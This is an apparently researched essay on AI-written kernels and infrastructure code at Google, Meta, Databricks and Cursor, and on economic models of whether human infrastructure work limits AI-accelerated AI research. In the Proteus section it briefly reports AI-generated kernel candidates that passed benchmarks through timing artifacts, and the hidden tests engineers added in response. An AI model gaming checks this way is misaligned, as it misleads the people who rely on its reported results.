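AI-written code already runs in production at Google and Meta, and in open-source software that other companies use to serve models. Most published speedups are for a single kernel. How much each one speeds up the whole system depends on how much of the total running time that kernel used to take, so a kernel can become several times faster with little effect on the system.

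### AlphaEvolve at Google

AlphaEvolve is a Google system that uses Gemini models to improve programs by evolutionary search. It made an important matrix multiplication kernel for Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

The kernel already existed, and AlphaEvolve improved the rule that decides how to cut the matrices into tiles. People chose the kernel, collected matrix shapes from its real users, and scored each proposed rule by the kernel's speed on TPUs. They kept half of the shapes out of the search and used them to check that the rule also worked on new shapes. Because the rule doesn't change what the kernel calculates, a bad one could only have slowed it down.

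If a kernel takes a share f of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the share of the total time saved is

f × (1 − 1/s)

With s = 1.23, the part in parentheses is 0.187, so a total saving of 1% means the kernel took about 5% of the training time (0.01 / 0.187). Even if AlphaEvolve had made the kernel infinitely fast, Gemini's training time would have fallen by only about 5%.

Frontier training compute is growing fivefold a year, so a 1% saving equals about two days of growth. Twenty separate 1% savings would shorten a run by 18%, so small gains can add up if AI keeps finding them. Google DeepMind says engineers also save time, because optimizing a kernel now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work.

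AlphaEvolve also found a short formula for assigning jobs to machines across Google's whole fleet. A machine that runs out of memory can't accept more jobs, even if most of its processors are idle. The formula gives priority to machines where a job would take a small and similar share of the free processors and memory. It recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. Engineers tested it in a simulator with past workloads before using it, and later measurements across the fleet confirmed the gain.

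Google DeepMind's later update, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), describes the system as a core part of Google's infrastructure. In two days, the system found better rules for deciding which data to keep in a cache, a job that had taken people months. It also reduced the extra data written to storage by Spanner, Google's distributed database, by 20%, and proposed a circuit that Google built into its next TPUs. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models. Klarna's code had probably been tuned much less than Gemini's, which would explain the much larger gain.

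### Kernels for Meta's ads models

Meta has an unusually large number of kernels to write because it runs more than 1,500 ranking models for ads, on chips from NVIDIA and AMD as well as its own MTIA chips. According to *KernelEvolve* (2025), a paper on the agent Meta built for this work, tuning a kernel for one kind of chip takes an expert two to eight weeks. New chips arrive every 12 to 18 months and make much of the old tuning obsolete.

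An engineer gives the agent an operation, a chip and a performance goal. The agent looks up documentation and tests hundreds of candidate kernels. No public model has been trained on code for Meta's MTIA chip, so Meta's engineers add the chip's manuals and known optimization patterns to the agent's reference library.

The resulting kernels ran 1.25 to 17 times as fast as PyTorch versions. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026), a company blog post, also reports gains for two complete models. One ads model handled over 60% more requests on the same NVIDIA GPUs, even though it already used torch.compile and NVIDIA's optimized libraries. Training throughput for another ads model rose by over 25% on MTIA.

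These gains are far larger than Gemini's 1%. Handling 60% more requests means each one takes 37.5% less computing time. If all of this saving came from faster kernels, those kernels must have taken at least 37.5% of the computing time before, compared with about 5% for the Gemini kernel. Meta's ads models use many unusual operations that the standard libraries don't cover, so AI could improve a much larger share of the computation. But each figure is for one model, and Meta may have chosen its best results to publish.

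An AI-written kernel can also be valuable because it makes an operation available on a chip, even if an expert could have written a faster one. The ads models use over 200 operations just to prepare their input data. If one of these has no kernel for the chip, Meta may have to run data preparation on separate CPU servers or delay the model's launch. For one production model on MTIA, the extra network traffic from using separate servers added 10–20 milliseconds, a large part of its time limit of under 100 milliseconds.

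### Kernels for serving language models

Serving software usually has to support many models and request sizes, so its kernels can't be ideal for all of them. The data company Databricks built Proteus, an agent system that writes a separate kernel for each request size. *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation* (Li, Khudia and Jin, September 2026) reports that Proteus's kernels for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 122B were 1.8 to 5.2 times faster on NVIDIA's B200 than the best available in vLLM, a widely used serving program.

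These figures are for individual kernels, and Databricks hasn't published a speedup for the whole model. If the kernels together took 20% of the total time, making them 1.8 times as fast would cut the total by 9%, and making them 5.2 times as fast would cut it by 16%.

In one search the Databricks engineers describe, the first kernel that passed the tests was slower than the reference, so the system split the search by input size. At one size, the best new kernel was 1.6 times as fast as the reference, but it is safe to use only at that size. The system also tried C++ instead of Triton, but those attempts failed to build or generate working code.

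Checking the kernels was harder than writing them. One candidate looked fast because it reused compiled code from an earlier attempt, and another because it recorded a series of GPU operations and replayed them together while the baseline started each one separately. The engineers then timed candidates and baselines the same way, using several timers where necessary, and hid some tests from the agent. AI can write many candidates in parallel, but each one needs repeated tests on a real GPU that isn't running anything else, so testing limits the speed of the search.

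*Kernel-Smith* (2026) measures both the kernel and the whole system. Its AI wrote kernels that two other open-source serving programs, SGLang and LMDeploy, have since adopted. Tested alone, the SGLang kernel, which prepares bookkeeping data for attention, ran 4.78 times as fast as the old code, but it cut total response time by an average of only 0.54% across 24 test settings. In one setting, SGLang became slightly slower. By the same formula as before, the old code took only about 0.7% of the total time.

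The LMDeploy kernel selects which experts in a mixture-of-experts model should process each token. It was only 1.36 times as fast as the old code, but it raised the throughput of DeepSeek-V3.2 by 1.85–3.00% because this step takes about 7–11% of the total time. The smaller kernel speedup therefore improved the system's overall performance several times as much as the larger one did.

AI handled the search for both kernels, but the developers extracted the original code, built tests with AI's help, integrated each new kernel and prepared it for review. They list automating more of the review process as future work.

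Developers are starting to measure whole systems more often. *FastKernels* (2026) is a benchmark that compares AI-written kernels with those in leading serving programs. It tests kernels that exchange data between GPUs by running them inside the models that use them. AMD's *GEAK v4* (2026) describes an agent that can start by looking for bottlenecks in a running SGLang or vLLM server, which avoids spending weeks of computing time on a kernel that hardly affects overall performance.

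### Did AI write Cursor's 41% speedup?

The largest published gain for training language models on many GPUs comes from Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool and trains its own mixture-of-experts model, Composer, on racks of 72 NVIDIA GPUs. The mixture-of-experts layers could take more than half of the training time, much of it spent moving tokens between GPUs. *Mixture-of-Kittens*, by Sul, Brown and colleagues, describes a single kernel that handles both the communication and the arithmetic for such a layer. In a test on 512 GPUs, it raised the throughput of the whole training system from 761 to 1,070 tokens per second per GPU, a 41% gain. Cursor now uses the kernel across tens of thousands of GPUs.

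The speedup depended on several design decisions. In many existing systems, the GPU that holds a token sends it to the GPU that needs it. The receiving GPU must then wait for signals from up to 71 others before it knows its data is complete. Cursor reversed this for the first exchange, so each GPU fetches the tokens it needs and knows when they have arrived. In a test, this reduced the signaling delay from 103 to 18 microseconds. Sending works better for the return trip, and the kernel can reuse the same list of tokens.

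Cursor also decided to give each GPU a fixed block of memory, which the GPU fills and empties in a loop without involving the CPU. Nobody knows in advance how many tokens each expert will receive, so software often stops to report the count to the CPU, which then sets aside enough memory. The CPUs in Cursor's machines are slow, so this step had left the GPUs idle.

According to Sul and colleagues, agents now write almost all single-operation kernels, and can often get them right on the first try if people tell them what design to use. This combined kernel was much harder, and agents helped a very small team write it faster. The engineers had built an extra layer of software to manage the complexity of a similar project a year earlier, but this time they didn't need it.

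The 41% can't all be credited to AI, since the team might have built the same kernel more slowly without it. The project is good evidence that AI assistance can make ambitious infrastructure work possible for a few people, which is different from automating their jobs.

| Project | What AI did | What people did | Gain for the part | Gain for the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, Gemini kernel | Found a rule for choosing tiles | Chose the kernel and the score | 23% faster | 1% less training time |
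| AlphaEvolve, job placement | Found a formula | Built the simulator and deployed the formula | – | 0.7% of Google's computing resources |
| KernelEvolve | Wrote and tested kernels | Set the operation, chip and goal | 1.25–17 times as fast | Over 60% more inference or 25% more training throughput, each for one model |
| Proteus | Wrote a kernel for each input size | Built the tests | 1.8–5.2 times faster | Not published |
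| Kernel-Smith, SGLang | Wrote the kernel | Prepared and integrated it | 4.78 times as fast | Average response time 0.54% shorter |
| Kernel-Smith, LMDeploy | Wrote the kernel | Prepared and integrated it | 1.36 times as fast | 1.85–3.00% more throughput |
| Mixture-of-Kittens | Wrote simpler kernels and helped with the main one | Designed the main kernel | Up to 2.37 times the throughput of public versions | 41% more training throughput |

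### Code that connects GPUs

There is much less public evidence about work that spans many machines. *CommBench* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the best test so far for code that moves data between GPUs. Its 101 tasks include writing collective operations, setting up connections, and combining communication with arithmetic. *CommBench* ran the resulting code on real NVIDIA and AMD machines and compared it with code written by experts or taken from production systems.

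GPT-5.5, with one attempt per task, wrote correct code for 57.4% of the tasks, but only 30.7% of its solutions were both correct and at least 95% as fast as the reference. Models did worst with specialized libraries. For one of these, Microsoft's MSCCL++, GPT-5.5 solved 17% of the tasks, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved none, even after five rounds of feedback.

Feedback helped a lot on other tasks. Ma and colleagues let two cheaper models revise their code until they had cost about as much as GPT-5.5's single attempt. Gemini 3.1 Pro's share of correct solutions rose from 36.6% to 66.3%, and 45.5% were also fast enough. On average, Claude Opus 4.7's correct solutions went from 16% slower than the reference to 12.5% faster. The single-attempt scores therefore understate what an agent could do. The test also predates GPT-6 Astra, which wrote much faster single-GPU kernels than earlier models.

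But even perfect scores would not show that AI can solve some of the hardest problems, because those problems don't appear on the small groups of GPUs that Ma and colleagues used to test code. For example, one fault at Meta dropped connections only beyond 64,000 GPUs.

There is even less evidence on using AI to choose how to divide a model among chips. The system in *InfraRSI*, described earlier, tuned such settings successfully, but on only 8 to 16 GPUs. Shen, Huang and Dong (2026) surveyed the whole field in *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure*. They found that AI methods for dividing models, routing requests and scheduling clusters were only emerging, and that researchers had barely explored using language models to manage checkpoints, handle slow machines or load training data. They concluded that the research so far doesn't show that language models can replace infrastructure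 specialists.

### Finding out why a run is slow or broken

A slow GPU can be harder to deal with than a broken one, because the run continues without reporting an error. *ARGUS* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a training job on 4,096 GPUs at the Chinese technology company Tencent. Some training steps took more than twice as long as they should have, which wasted almost 24,000 GPU-hours, or 7% of the job's computing time.

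Tencent's ARGUS system relies mostly on statistics. It records which kernels run on each GPU and for how long, which slows training by less than 2%. It first looks for steps that took too long, then for GPUs that lagged behind the others, and finally for kernels that ran unusually slowly on those GPUs. Checking individual GPUs matters because a slow one can make the network look faulty. The other GPUs finish their arithmetic early and wait for it in the next collective operation, so the logs show slow communication everywhere.

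ARGUS can narrow a search from more than 10,000 GPUs to a handful, but engineers still have to confirm the cause. An AI agent might be able to do some of that work using ARGUS's measurements.

*SIGMA* (2025), another system, already uses language models to look for faults in a live training cluster. One agent gathers measurements and looks for machines that behave differently from the rest, which can indicate a fault because healthy machines in a training job all do similar work at the same time. Another agent examines the evidence and requests more if it is ambiguous. The developers treat the final diagnosis as an unverified hypothesis. They also use language models to write new detection rules, which ordinary software can then apply with little computation. Over time, these routine checks could replace some of the investigations that needed AI.

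AI has gone further in managing experiments. Meta's *Ranking Engineer Agent (REA)* (2026) describes an agent that proposes changes to ads models, launches training jobs, debugs the ones that fail, and keeps working for days or weeks. People approve important decisions. A failed experiment usually affects only that experiment, so Meta can safely give this agent more freedom than it could give an agent managing a whole cluster.

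Much less is public about AI responding to serious incidents. According to Shen and colleagues, researchers have tested AI's diagnoses, but not its fixes, on incidents in production systems. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can find the code that caused real failures in distributed systems such as databases. These failures share some features with those in training runs, including misleading symptoms and causes far from where the error appears. But training runs can also fail in ways that databases don't, such as when gradients are slightly wrong for weeks.

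AI companies may be well ahead of the published research on using AI to handle incidents. They have years of private incident records, and publishing their results could reveal weaknesses in their systems. The lack of public examples is therefore weak evidence that AI doesn't already handle incidents at the leading companies.

### Rewriting programs that have good tests

AI can take on much larger programs when it has a reliable way to check its work. In 2026, engineers used AI to rewrite both Bun, which runs JavaScript, and the software behind GitHub's Copilot agent. Both projects had thorough test suites, so the AI could use each failed test to identify which behavior to fix. It could repeat this thousands of times without anyone explaining what the program was supposed to do.

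*Let AI Agents Write Your Serving Stack with VibeServe* (Kamahori, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that write a complete program for serving one model on one kind of hardware. Their program for Llama 3.1 8B, a common model, matched vLLM and SGLang on an H100. On less common setups, their programs were 1.69 to 6.27 times as fast. Agents can check most of this work without a special test suite by comparing their program's answers with those of an existing program for the same model.

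Large training runs are different because some of their requirements are hard to turn into tests. If an AI rewrote a training framework, the new version could pass every existing test and still cause problems like GPT-4.5's rare crashes or Apertus' late gradients. Checking for such problems might take weeks on thousands of GPUs.

Engineers can reduce this problem by limiting what AI can change. AlphaEvolve's rule for choosing tiles could affect a kernel's speed but not what it calculated. Its formula for placing jobs only ranked machines that Google's scheduler had already found suitable. A mistake in either would have wasted some computing power without corrupting anyone's work. The same approach could cover many settings in a training system, but not a new optimizer or a change to how gradients move between GPUs.

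### Why people still decide what to release

A mistake in a large training run can lose far more time than a typical improvement saves. Suppose a new kernel would shorten a 90-day run by 1%, or 0.9 days. If engineers discover a hidden error in it after two weeks and have to return to a checkpoint from before the change, they lose 14 days. The change is worth making in that run only if the chance of such an error is below about 6% (0.9 / 14). The kernel would also speed up later runs, which makes a somewhat larger risk acceptable, but a company might prefer to test it on a smaller run first.

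Numerical errors make the risk hard to estimate because ordinary tests can miss them. Cursor's engineers used eight-bit arithmetic in most of the mixture-of-experts layer, but kept the one expert that processes every token in 16 bits because its precision affected stability. They also designed the kernel to produce identical bits from identical input. This helps with debugging, because any difference between two identical runs must come from somewhere else, such as faulty hardware or other software.

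Chip designs are even harder to correct after release. AlphaEvolve's first proposed change to a TPU circuit had to pass strict checks that the circuit still did the same calculation. AlphaEvolve also wrote the change in Verilog, which Google's chip designers already use, so they could read and review it. Google DeepMind says it likes the job-placement formula for similar reasons, because engineers can understand it, debug it and predict what it will do.

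Human review matters less when automatic tests cover most of what could go wrong. KernelEvolve searches for kernels, tests them and profiles them without an engineer checking each candidate, and Meta describes the final kernels as ready for production. If a new kernel slows down an ads model, engineers can switch back to the old version. Replacing the communication library in the middle of a frontier training run is much riskier, and a company might reasonably want an engineer to approve the change even if AI wrote every line.

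This kind of approval doesn't have to take many people. An engineer who reviews ten finished proposals a day can support much more infrastructure work than one who writes one kernel in two weeks. But the engineer has to understand the proposals well enough to catch errors that tests miss, and that becomes harder as AI produces more code. The Databricks engineers already found that their progress depended on how quickly they could come to trust new kernels, because writing them had become easy.

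## Does one part left to humans hold back the whole?

Leaving infrastructure work to people would probably slow an AI-driven acceleration but not prevent it. The size of the slowdown depends on how much of AI development is infrastructure work and how easily other work can make up for a shortage of it. AI would fail to speed up development only if no other work could make up for the shortage, AI gave infrastructure engineers no help, and nobody else could join them.

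### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law comes from computing, where engineers use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it improves. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose infrastructure makes up 20% of AI development work and people keep doing it at their old speed, while AI makes everything else 10 times faster. A project that used to take 100 days would now take 28, with 20 days for infrastructure and 8 for everything else, so it would go about 3.6 times faster. Even if the other work took no time, the 20 days of infrastructure work would remain, so the project could go at most 5 times faster.

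The 20% is only an illustration. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that Anthropic has sorted its model development into 378 kinds of task, weighted by staff time, but hasn't published the list. If infrastructure were 10% of the work, the speedup would be 5.3 times, with a ceiling of 10, and at 40% it would be 2.2 times, with a ceiling of 2.5.

Once everything else is 10 times faster, infrastructure takes up 71% of the remaining time, so further help matters most there. Making the other work 20 times faster instead of 10 would raise the overall speedup only from 3.6 to 4.2. AI could instead make infrastructure engineers twice as fast, without replacing any of them, which would raise the overall speedup from 3.6 to 5.6 and its ceiling from 5 to 10.

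The law can overstate the speedup because it assumes that time saved on research can go straight into infrastructure, when in a company different people do the two jobs. Suppose a company has 20 infrastructure engineers and 80 other technical staff, and every experiment needs a fixed amount of the engineers' time. If the 80 become 10 times as productive and nobody changes jobs, the company can't run any more experiments, because its infrastructure engineers are already busy. To go 3.6 times as fast, the company would need 51 of the 80 to become infrastructure engineers. If only 20 switched, it would go twice as fast.

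### How easily other work can make up for a shortage

Experiments don't all need a fixed amount of infrastructure work, and companies can partly work around a shortage of it. Economists describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, written σ. With the same weights as before, it is

output = (0.8 × A^r + 0.2 × H^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

A is the amount of automated work and H is the amount of human infrastructure work, and both equal 1 before AI helps. Output is the smaller of A and H when σ is 0, and A^0.8 × H^0.2 when σ is 1.

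Kwa (2026), a note by a METR researcher, uses a version in which people divide their time between the two kinds of work as productively as possible. For the same example, that version is

speedup = (0.8 × 10^(σ − 1) + 0.2)^(1/(σ − 1))

The table gives the results of both when everything except infrastructure goes 10 times faster. The ceilings are for an unlimited speedup of the other work.

| Elasticity (σ) | Speedup if people keep their jobs | Speedup if people move freely | Ceiling if people keep their jobs | Ceiling if people move freely |
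|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.6 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 5 | 25 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 6.3 | None | None |
| 2 | 7.5 | 8.2 | None | None |

An elasticity of 0 means that nothing can replace the missing work. When Meta's jobs lost connections beyond 64,000 GPUs, having ten times as many research ideas wouldn't have got them running. If all infrastructure work were like this and nobody could switch to it from other work, AI couldn't speed up development until it sped up infrastructure work.

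At 0.5, researchers can work around the shortage, but less and less effectively. While the kernel engineers are busy, a researcher can test an idea on a smaller model or put up with slow code. A company that did this for everything would learn little about how its ideas work at full scale, so output still has a ceiling.

At an elasticity of substitution of 1, 0.25% more of the other work always offsets a 1% drop in infrastructure work. Better algorithms can provide this kind of offset. A training method that needs a third less computation saves as much as raising MFU from 40% to 60%, so finding one makes up for kernels that nobody had time to tune.

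An elasticity of 2 seems too high for a company that runs its own large clusters. At that value, the formula gives a 6.4-fold increase in output even with no infrastructure work, but a cluster that nobody repairs soon stops working. The value might fit a small lab that rents a cluster and uses public software, because people at other companies do most of its infrastructure work.

The elasticity is probably also higher over a year than over a night. If a run fails at 2 a.m., only someone who understands the system can restart it. Given a year, the company can train more people, buy a managed service, or redesign the system so it fails less often.

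### What companies can do about the shortage

Forethought points out that when AI takes over some research tasks, people can concentrate on the tasks it can't do. Many AI researchers already write training code, so some could probably help with experiment tooling or data pipelines within weeks. Learning to debug a network of 100,000 GPUs would take much longer, and the few people who already know how would have to teach the others while doing their own work.

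A company can also choose research that needs less infrastructure. Testing new training data on a standard model design needs no new kernels, while testing a new kind of attention may need several. If such choices cut infrastructure from 20% of the work to 10%, Amdahl's law gives a speedup of 5.3 instead of 3.6. If the engineers also work twice as fast, the speedup is 7.1 and the ceiling is 20. But the company might miss some of the best ideas, because many of them, like mixture-of-experts models, run well only after a lot of engineering.

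Faster research could also create more infrastructure work. Researchers who try ten times as many unusual designs will need many more kernels. AI can already write most of those, so people would increasingly be left with the difficult problems, such as rare crashes and faults that appear only at full scale.

### Evidence on the elasticity

There seems to be no published measurement of how well other research can replace infrastructure work. The closest evidence is about coding. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and Kwa uses this to estimate the elasticity of substitution between coding and researchers' other work.

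Suppose coding used to take half of researchers' time. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, the amount of code could at most double, because even instant coding would only let researchers spend twice as long on their other work. An eightfold increase in code therefore rules out fixed proportions. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, that increase would require AI to make coding 114 times faster, and researchers would now spend only 3.5% of their time on it. With an elasticity of 0.5, coding would have to be 23 times faster and take 17% of their time. Kwa finds anything more extreme than the second case implausible and concludes that the elasticity is at least 0.5.

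This depends heavily on the extra code being useful. Nate Rush, a colleague who disagrees with the size of Kwa's update, suggests the real increase might be closer to 2.5-fold, because AI writes longer code and people use it for things that hardly matter. By the same formula, an elasticity of 0.3 would then require coding to be only about 5 times faster, which is easy to believe. So the data still count against fixed proportions, but they don't establish a minimum elasticity of 0.5. Researchers can also switch between coding and thinking many times a day, so the data are a poor guide to how well researchers could replace network engineers.

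Economic models of AI-driven growth usually assume an elasticity between tasks of 0.5 to 0.67. Tadepalli uses 0.61 and tests values from 0 to 0.83. These numbers come largely from economy-wide studies of how machines replace workers, so they are weak evidence about AI companies. With 0.61, the example gives a speedup of 4.5 if people stay in their current jobs and 5.2 if they move freely between jobs.

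### A bet against Amdahl's law

The argument becomes more important for very large speedups. *AI 2027*, a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, estimates how much AI would multiply the pace of AI research at several milestones:

- *Superhuman coder (5 times):* can do any coding task that the best engineer at an AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply.
- *Superhuman AI researcher (25 times):* can do the best human researcher's job faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies.
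- *Superintelligent AI researcher (250 times):* is vastly better at AI research than the best human.
- *Artificial superintelligence (2,000 times):* is much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

Steve Newman (2025), in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, argued that speedups like these require AI to accelerate almost every detail of the process. Developing a model also involves collecting and cleaning data, designing evaluations and managing training runs, and some of this work will be harder to automate than the rest. Newman noted that Amdahl's law often becomes a problem when engineers try to make a system even twice as fast.

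*AI 2027* answered that even if AI didn't speed up running experiments, which might take half of researchers' time, it could more than double progress by choosing much better ones. Newman replied that this treats progress as the product of two factors, when it depends on many activities that can't all make up for one another. AI would also probably learn to carry out experiments before it learned to choose them well.

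In the comments, Newman gave an example with 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. If AI gave little help with 10 of them, at least 1% of the work would stay slow, so progress could be at most 100 times faster.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, replied that a superhuman AI researcher is by definition at least as good as people at all 200 activities, including those 10. Each copy also works 30 times as fast as a person, so even if AI were no better than people at those 10 activities and extra copies didn't help, the limit would rise from 100 to 3,000. Newman had been thinking of activities at which AI was incompetent, so that running it faster would only produce bad work faster. Greenblatt answered that an AI like that wouldn't count as a superhuman AI researcher.

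Eli Lifland, an author of *AI 2027*, agreed with Greenblatt and explained that the milestones cover everything researchers and engineers at the leading companies now do to make AI better at AI research. Lifland also expected AI's abilities to be more uniform than Newman did.

Newman accepted that the objection came mainly from a misunderstanding of the milestones. The remaining objection was that AI would take longer to reach the milestones than *AI 2027* estimated, or that AI with narrower abilities would bring smaller speedups.

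The milestones in *AI 2027*, like Forethought's threshold for full automation, require automating infrastructure by definition, because a superhuman coder has to be better than all research engineers at all purely engineering work. Infrastructure can therefore delay that milestone but can't hold back progress after it. One commenter distinguished maintaining the distributed training system from buying chips, securing power and building data centers. The milestones clearly cover the maintenance but may not cover the other tasks.

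### How small does the human share have to be?

Amdahl's law allows a speedup of 250 only if people do no more than 0.4% of the original work. Tadepalli's model is much less strict, because people move to the tasks that AI can't do and plentiful AI work partly makes up for the rest. If people alone can do a share h of the tasks, the most research the company can do, compared with what its staff did without AI, is

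ceiling = h^(−1/(1 − σ))

With σ = 0 this is Amdahl's limit of 1/h. With Tadepalli's 0.61, a human share of 20% allows a speedup of 62.

| Speedup | Largest human share under Amdahl's law | Largest human share with an elasticity of 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 53% |
| 25 | 4% | 28% |
| 250 | 0.4% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 0.05% | 5% |

These limits assume unlimited AI labor. If 20% of the tasks still required people and AI supplied 100 times as much labor as the human staff, research would go a little over 30 times faster. The model also assumes any researcher can do any remaining task, which is unrealistic if those tasks are mostly specialized infrastructure work.

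Under the formula, a company could become 10 times faster even if people permanently kept the infrastructure work. But if people kept a fixed share of the work, progress couldn't keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, because research speed would eventually approach the ceiling. To keep accelerating, the company would have to keep shrinking the human share, although that share would never have to reach zero.

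Tadepalli uses the length of the tasks that AI can complete to estimate how fast the share of work left to people is shrinking. In 85% of simulations, it shrank fast enough to sustain an acceleration. An acceleration also requires each chip to supply more and more AI research labor, which happened in only 56%. This suggests that the compute needed to run AI researchers is more likely to stop the acceleration than the tasks left to people are. But task length may be a poor measure of difficulty for infrastructure work. A fault that appears only on a full-size cluster is hard to fix because engineers can rarely reproduce it, even if the repair itself takes an hour.

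### Computing power as a second scarce input

In the discussion of Newman's post, Greenblatt argued that computing power was the serious obstacle to very large speedups. Pure mathematics needs hardly any computing power, so a billion fast copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians would surely speed it up enormously. But AI researchers have to test their ideas on chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes this need for computing power as one of the strongest objections to the idea that AI could keep accelerating its own development without more hardware.

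Experiments use a lot of computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to the final training runs of released models.

More labor might reduce this need, because researchers with more time can design experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. But they may eventually have to test an idea at nearly full scale, and more thinking can't replace that test.

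*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily labor and computing power can replace each other. Its data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations of one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If companies respond to such a change by buying far more computing power per employee, the two are easy to substitute. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which means they are very easy to substitute.

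The result reversed when Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power. Frontier models grew so quickly that an experiment of nearly their size became more expensive, even as each calculation became cheaper. The elasticity was then −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless unless the company can also run more large experiments.

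The data are too weak to decide between these results. Whitfill and Wu had one figure for how OpenAI divided its computing power between research and training in 2024, and they applied it to every company and year. This effectively assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

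In a research note for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham listed several bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fizzle out, including data, experiments and the computing power for training and running models. They didn't find overwhelming evidence for any of these bottlenecks and couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Many estimates fall between the two extremes and use an elasticity of 1. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) assume that computing power contributes about two thirds of research effort and labor one third. Doubling labor alone then raises research effort by only 26% (2^(1/3) = 1.26). Accounting for this reduced their estimate of the returns to research to about a third of its previous value, below the level at which progress would keep accelerating by itself. They propose giving research teams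 randomly chosen computing budgets to find out how much the budgets matter.

Greenblatt gives labor more weight. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April 2026, uses this rule of thumb:

speed of research = (speed of staff)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

By this rule, staff who work 4 times as fast would make research about 2.15 times as fast. AI progress as a whole would be only 1.75 times as fast, because about a third of it comes from larger training runs.

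The same rule shows how much a human infrastructure team would slow research when computing power is also scarce. If staff as a whole worked 3.6 times as fast, as in the first example, research would go twice as fast. If AI also made infrastructure work 10 times as fast, research would go 3.5 times as fast. So automating infrastructure would make labor 2.8 times as productive but research only about 1.8 times as fast. The exponents are uncertain, and Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for labor. At 0.3, research would go 1.5 times as fast without infrastructure automation and 2.0 times as fast with it. At 0.7, those figures would be 2.4 and 5.0.

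Greenblatt also thinks better judgment could make the same chips far more productive. Greenblatt guesses that the median employee at an AI company is about 10 times worse at using computing power than the best one. An AI that exceeded the best employee by twice that gap, or two more factors of 10, would be 100 times better than that employee. This is speculative, since nobody knows whether the gains continue so far beyond human ability.

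### Infrastructure engineers create computing power

These calculations treat labor and computing power as separate inputs, but infrastructure engineers use labor to get more computing power out of the same chips. If they raise MFU from 40% to 60%, the company can run 1.5 times as many experiments. By Greenblatt's rule, research then goes 1.2 times as fast, even if nobody else works any faster.

Infrastructure engineering is most valuable when computing power is most scarce. If Whitfill and Wu's lower elasticity estimate is right and a company already has more researchers than its chips can support, doubling the researchers' speed would not speed up research. Getting 1.5 times as much computation out of the chips, however, could make research 1.5 times as fast. A severe compute bottleneck is therefore a reason to automate infrastructure engineering early, since leaving it to an overloaded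 human team would hold research back more.

More usable computing power doesn't always let a company run more near-frontier experiments. Suppose a company uses 10 units of computing power for its final training run and 90 for experiments, and better infrastructure raises its usable total from 100 units to 150. If the training run stays the same size, the company has 140 units left for experiments, 56% more than before. If it makes the training run 50% larger, each near-frontier experiment also needs 50% more computing power, and the company can't run any more of them than before. Whitfill and Wu make the same point about better algorithms.

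AI systems that do research run on chips, so infrastructure work can also increase the supply of research labor. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If engineers double how fast those models generate text, the same chips can do twice as much AI work. Tadepalli estimates that the efficiency of running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, so a doubling equals about nine months of progress on the requirement that looks hardest to meet.

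This weakens the compute objection but doesn't remove it, because utilization has an upper limit. Algorithms have had much more room for improvement. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the computation needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years. Forethought relies on such gains to get around the compute bottleneck, since a more efficient algorithm also reduces the compute needed for the next experiment.

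Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model. This could produce a "growth spurt" that stalls once most of the remaining cost lies in the parts that AI can't improve. An AI that automated all kernel work but couldn't improve model designs would bring a quick gain of this kind. Human research, rather than infrastructure engineering, would then limit further progress.

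## Has AI already sped up AI development without full automation of infrastructure?

AI has already sped up AI development at Anthropic, probably by a lot, although it still works there mainly as an assistant. The best evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data in 2026. It estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, and it attributes most of the acceleration to AI. This is strong evidence that AI can speed up development before it has automated infrastructure engineering, but much weaker evidence about how far the acceleration can go while people still do part of that work.

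### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The assessment ran from August 12 to October 29, and METR published the findings on November 5 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The researchers interviewed about 15 key employees. They also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and staff numbers, internal surveys, and spending on AI agents. They didn't run their own tests of the unreleased models.

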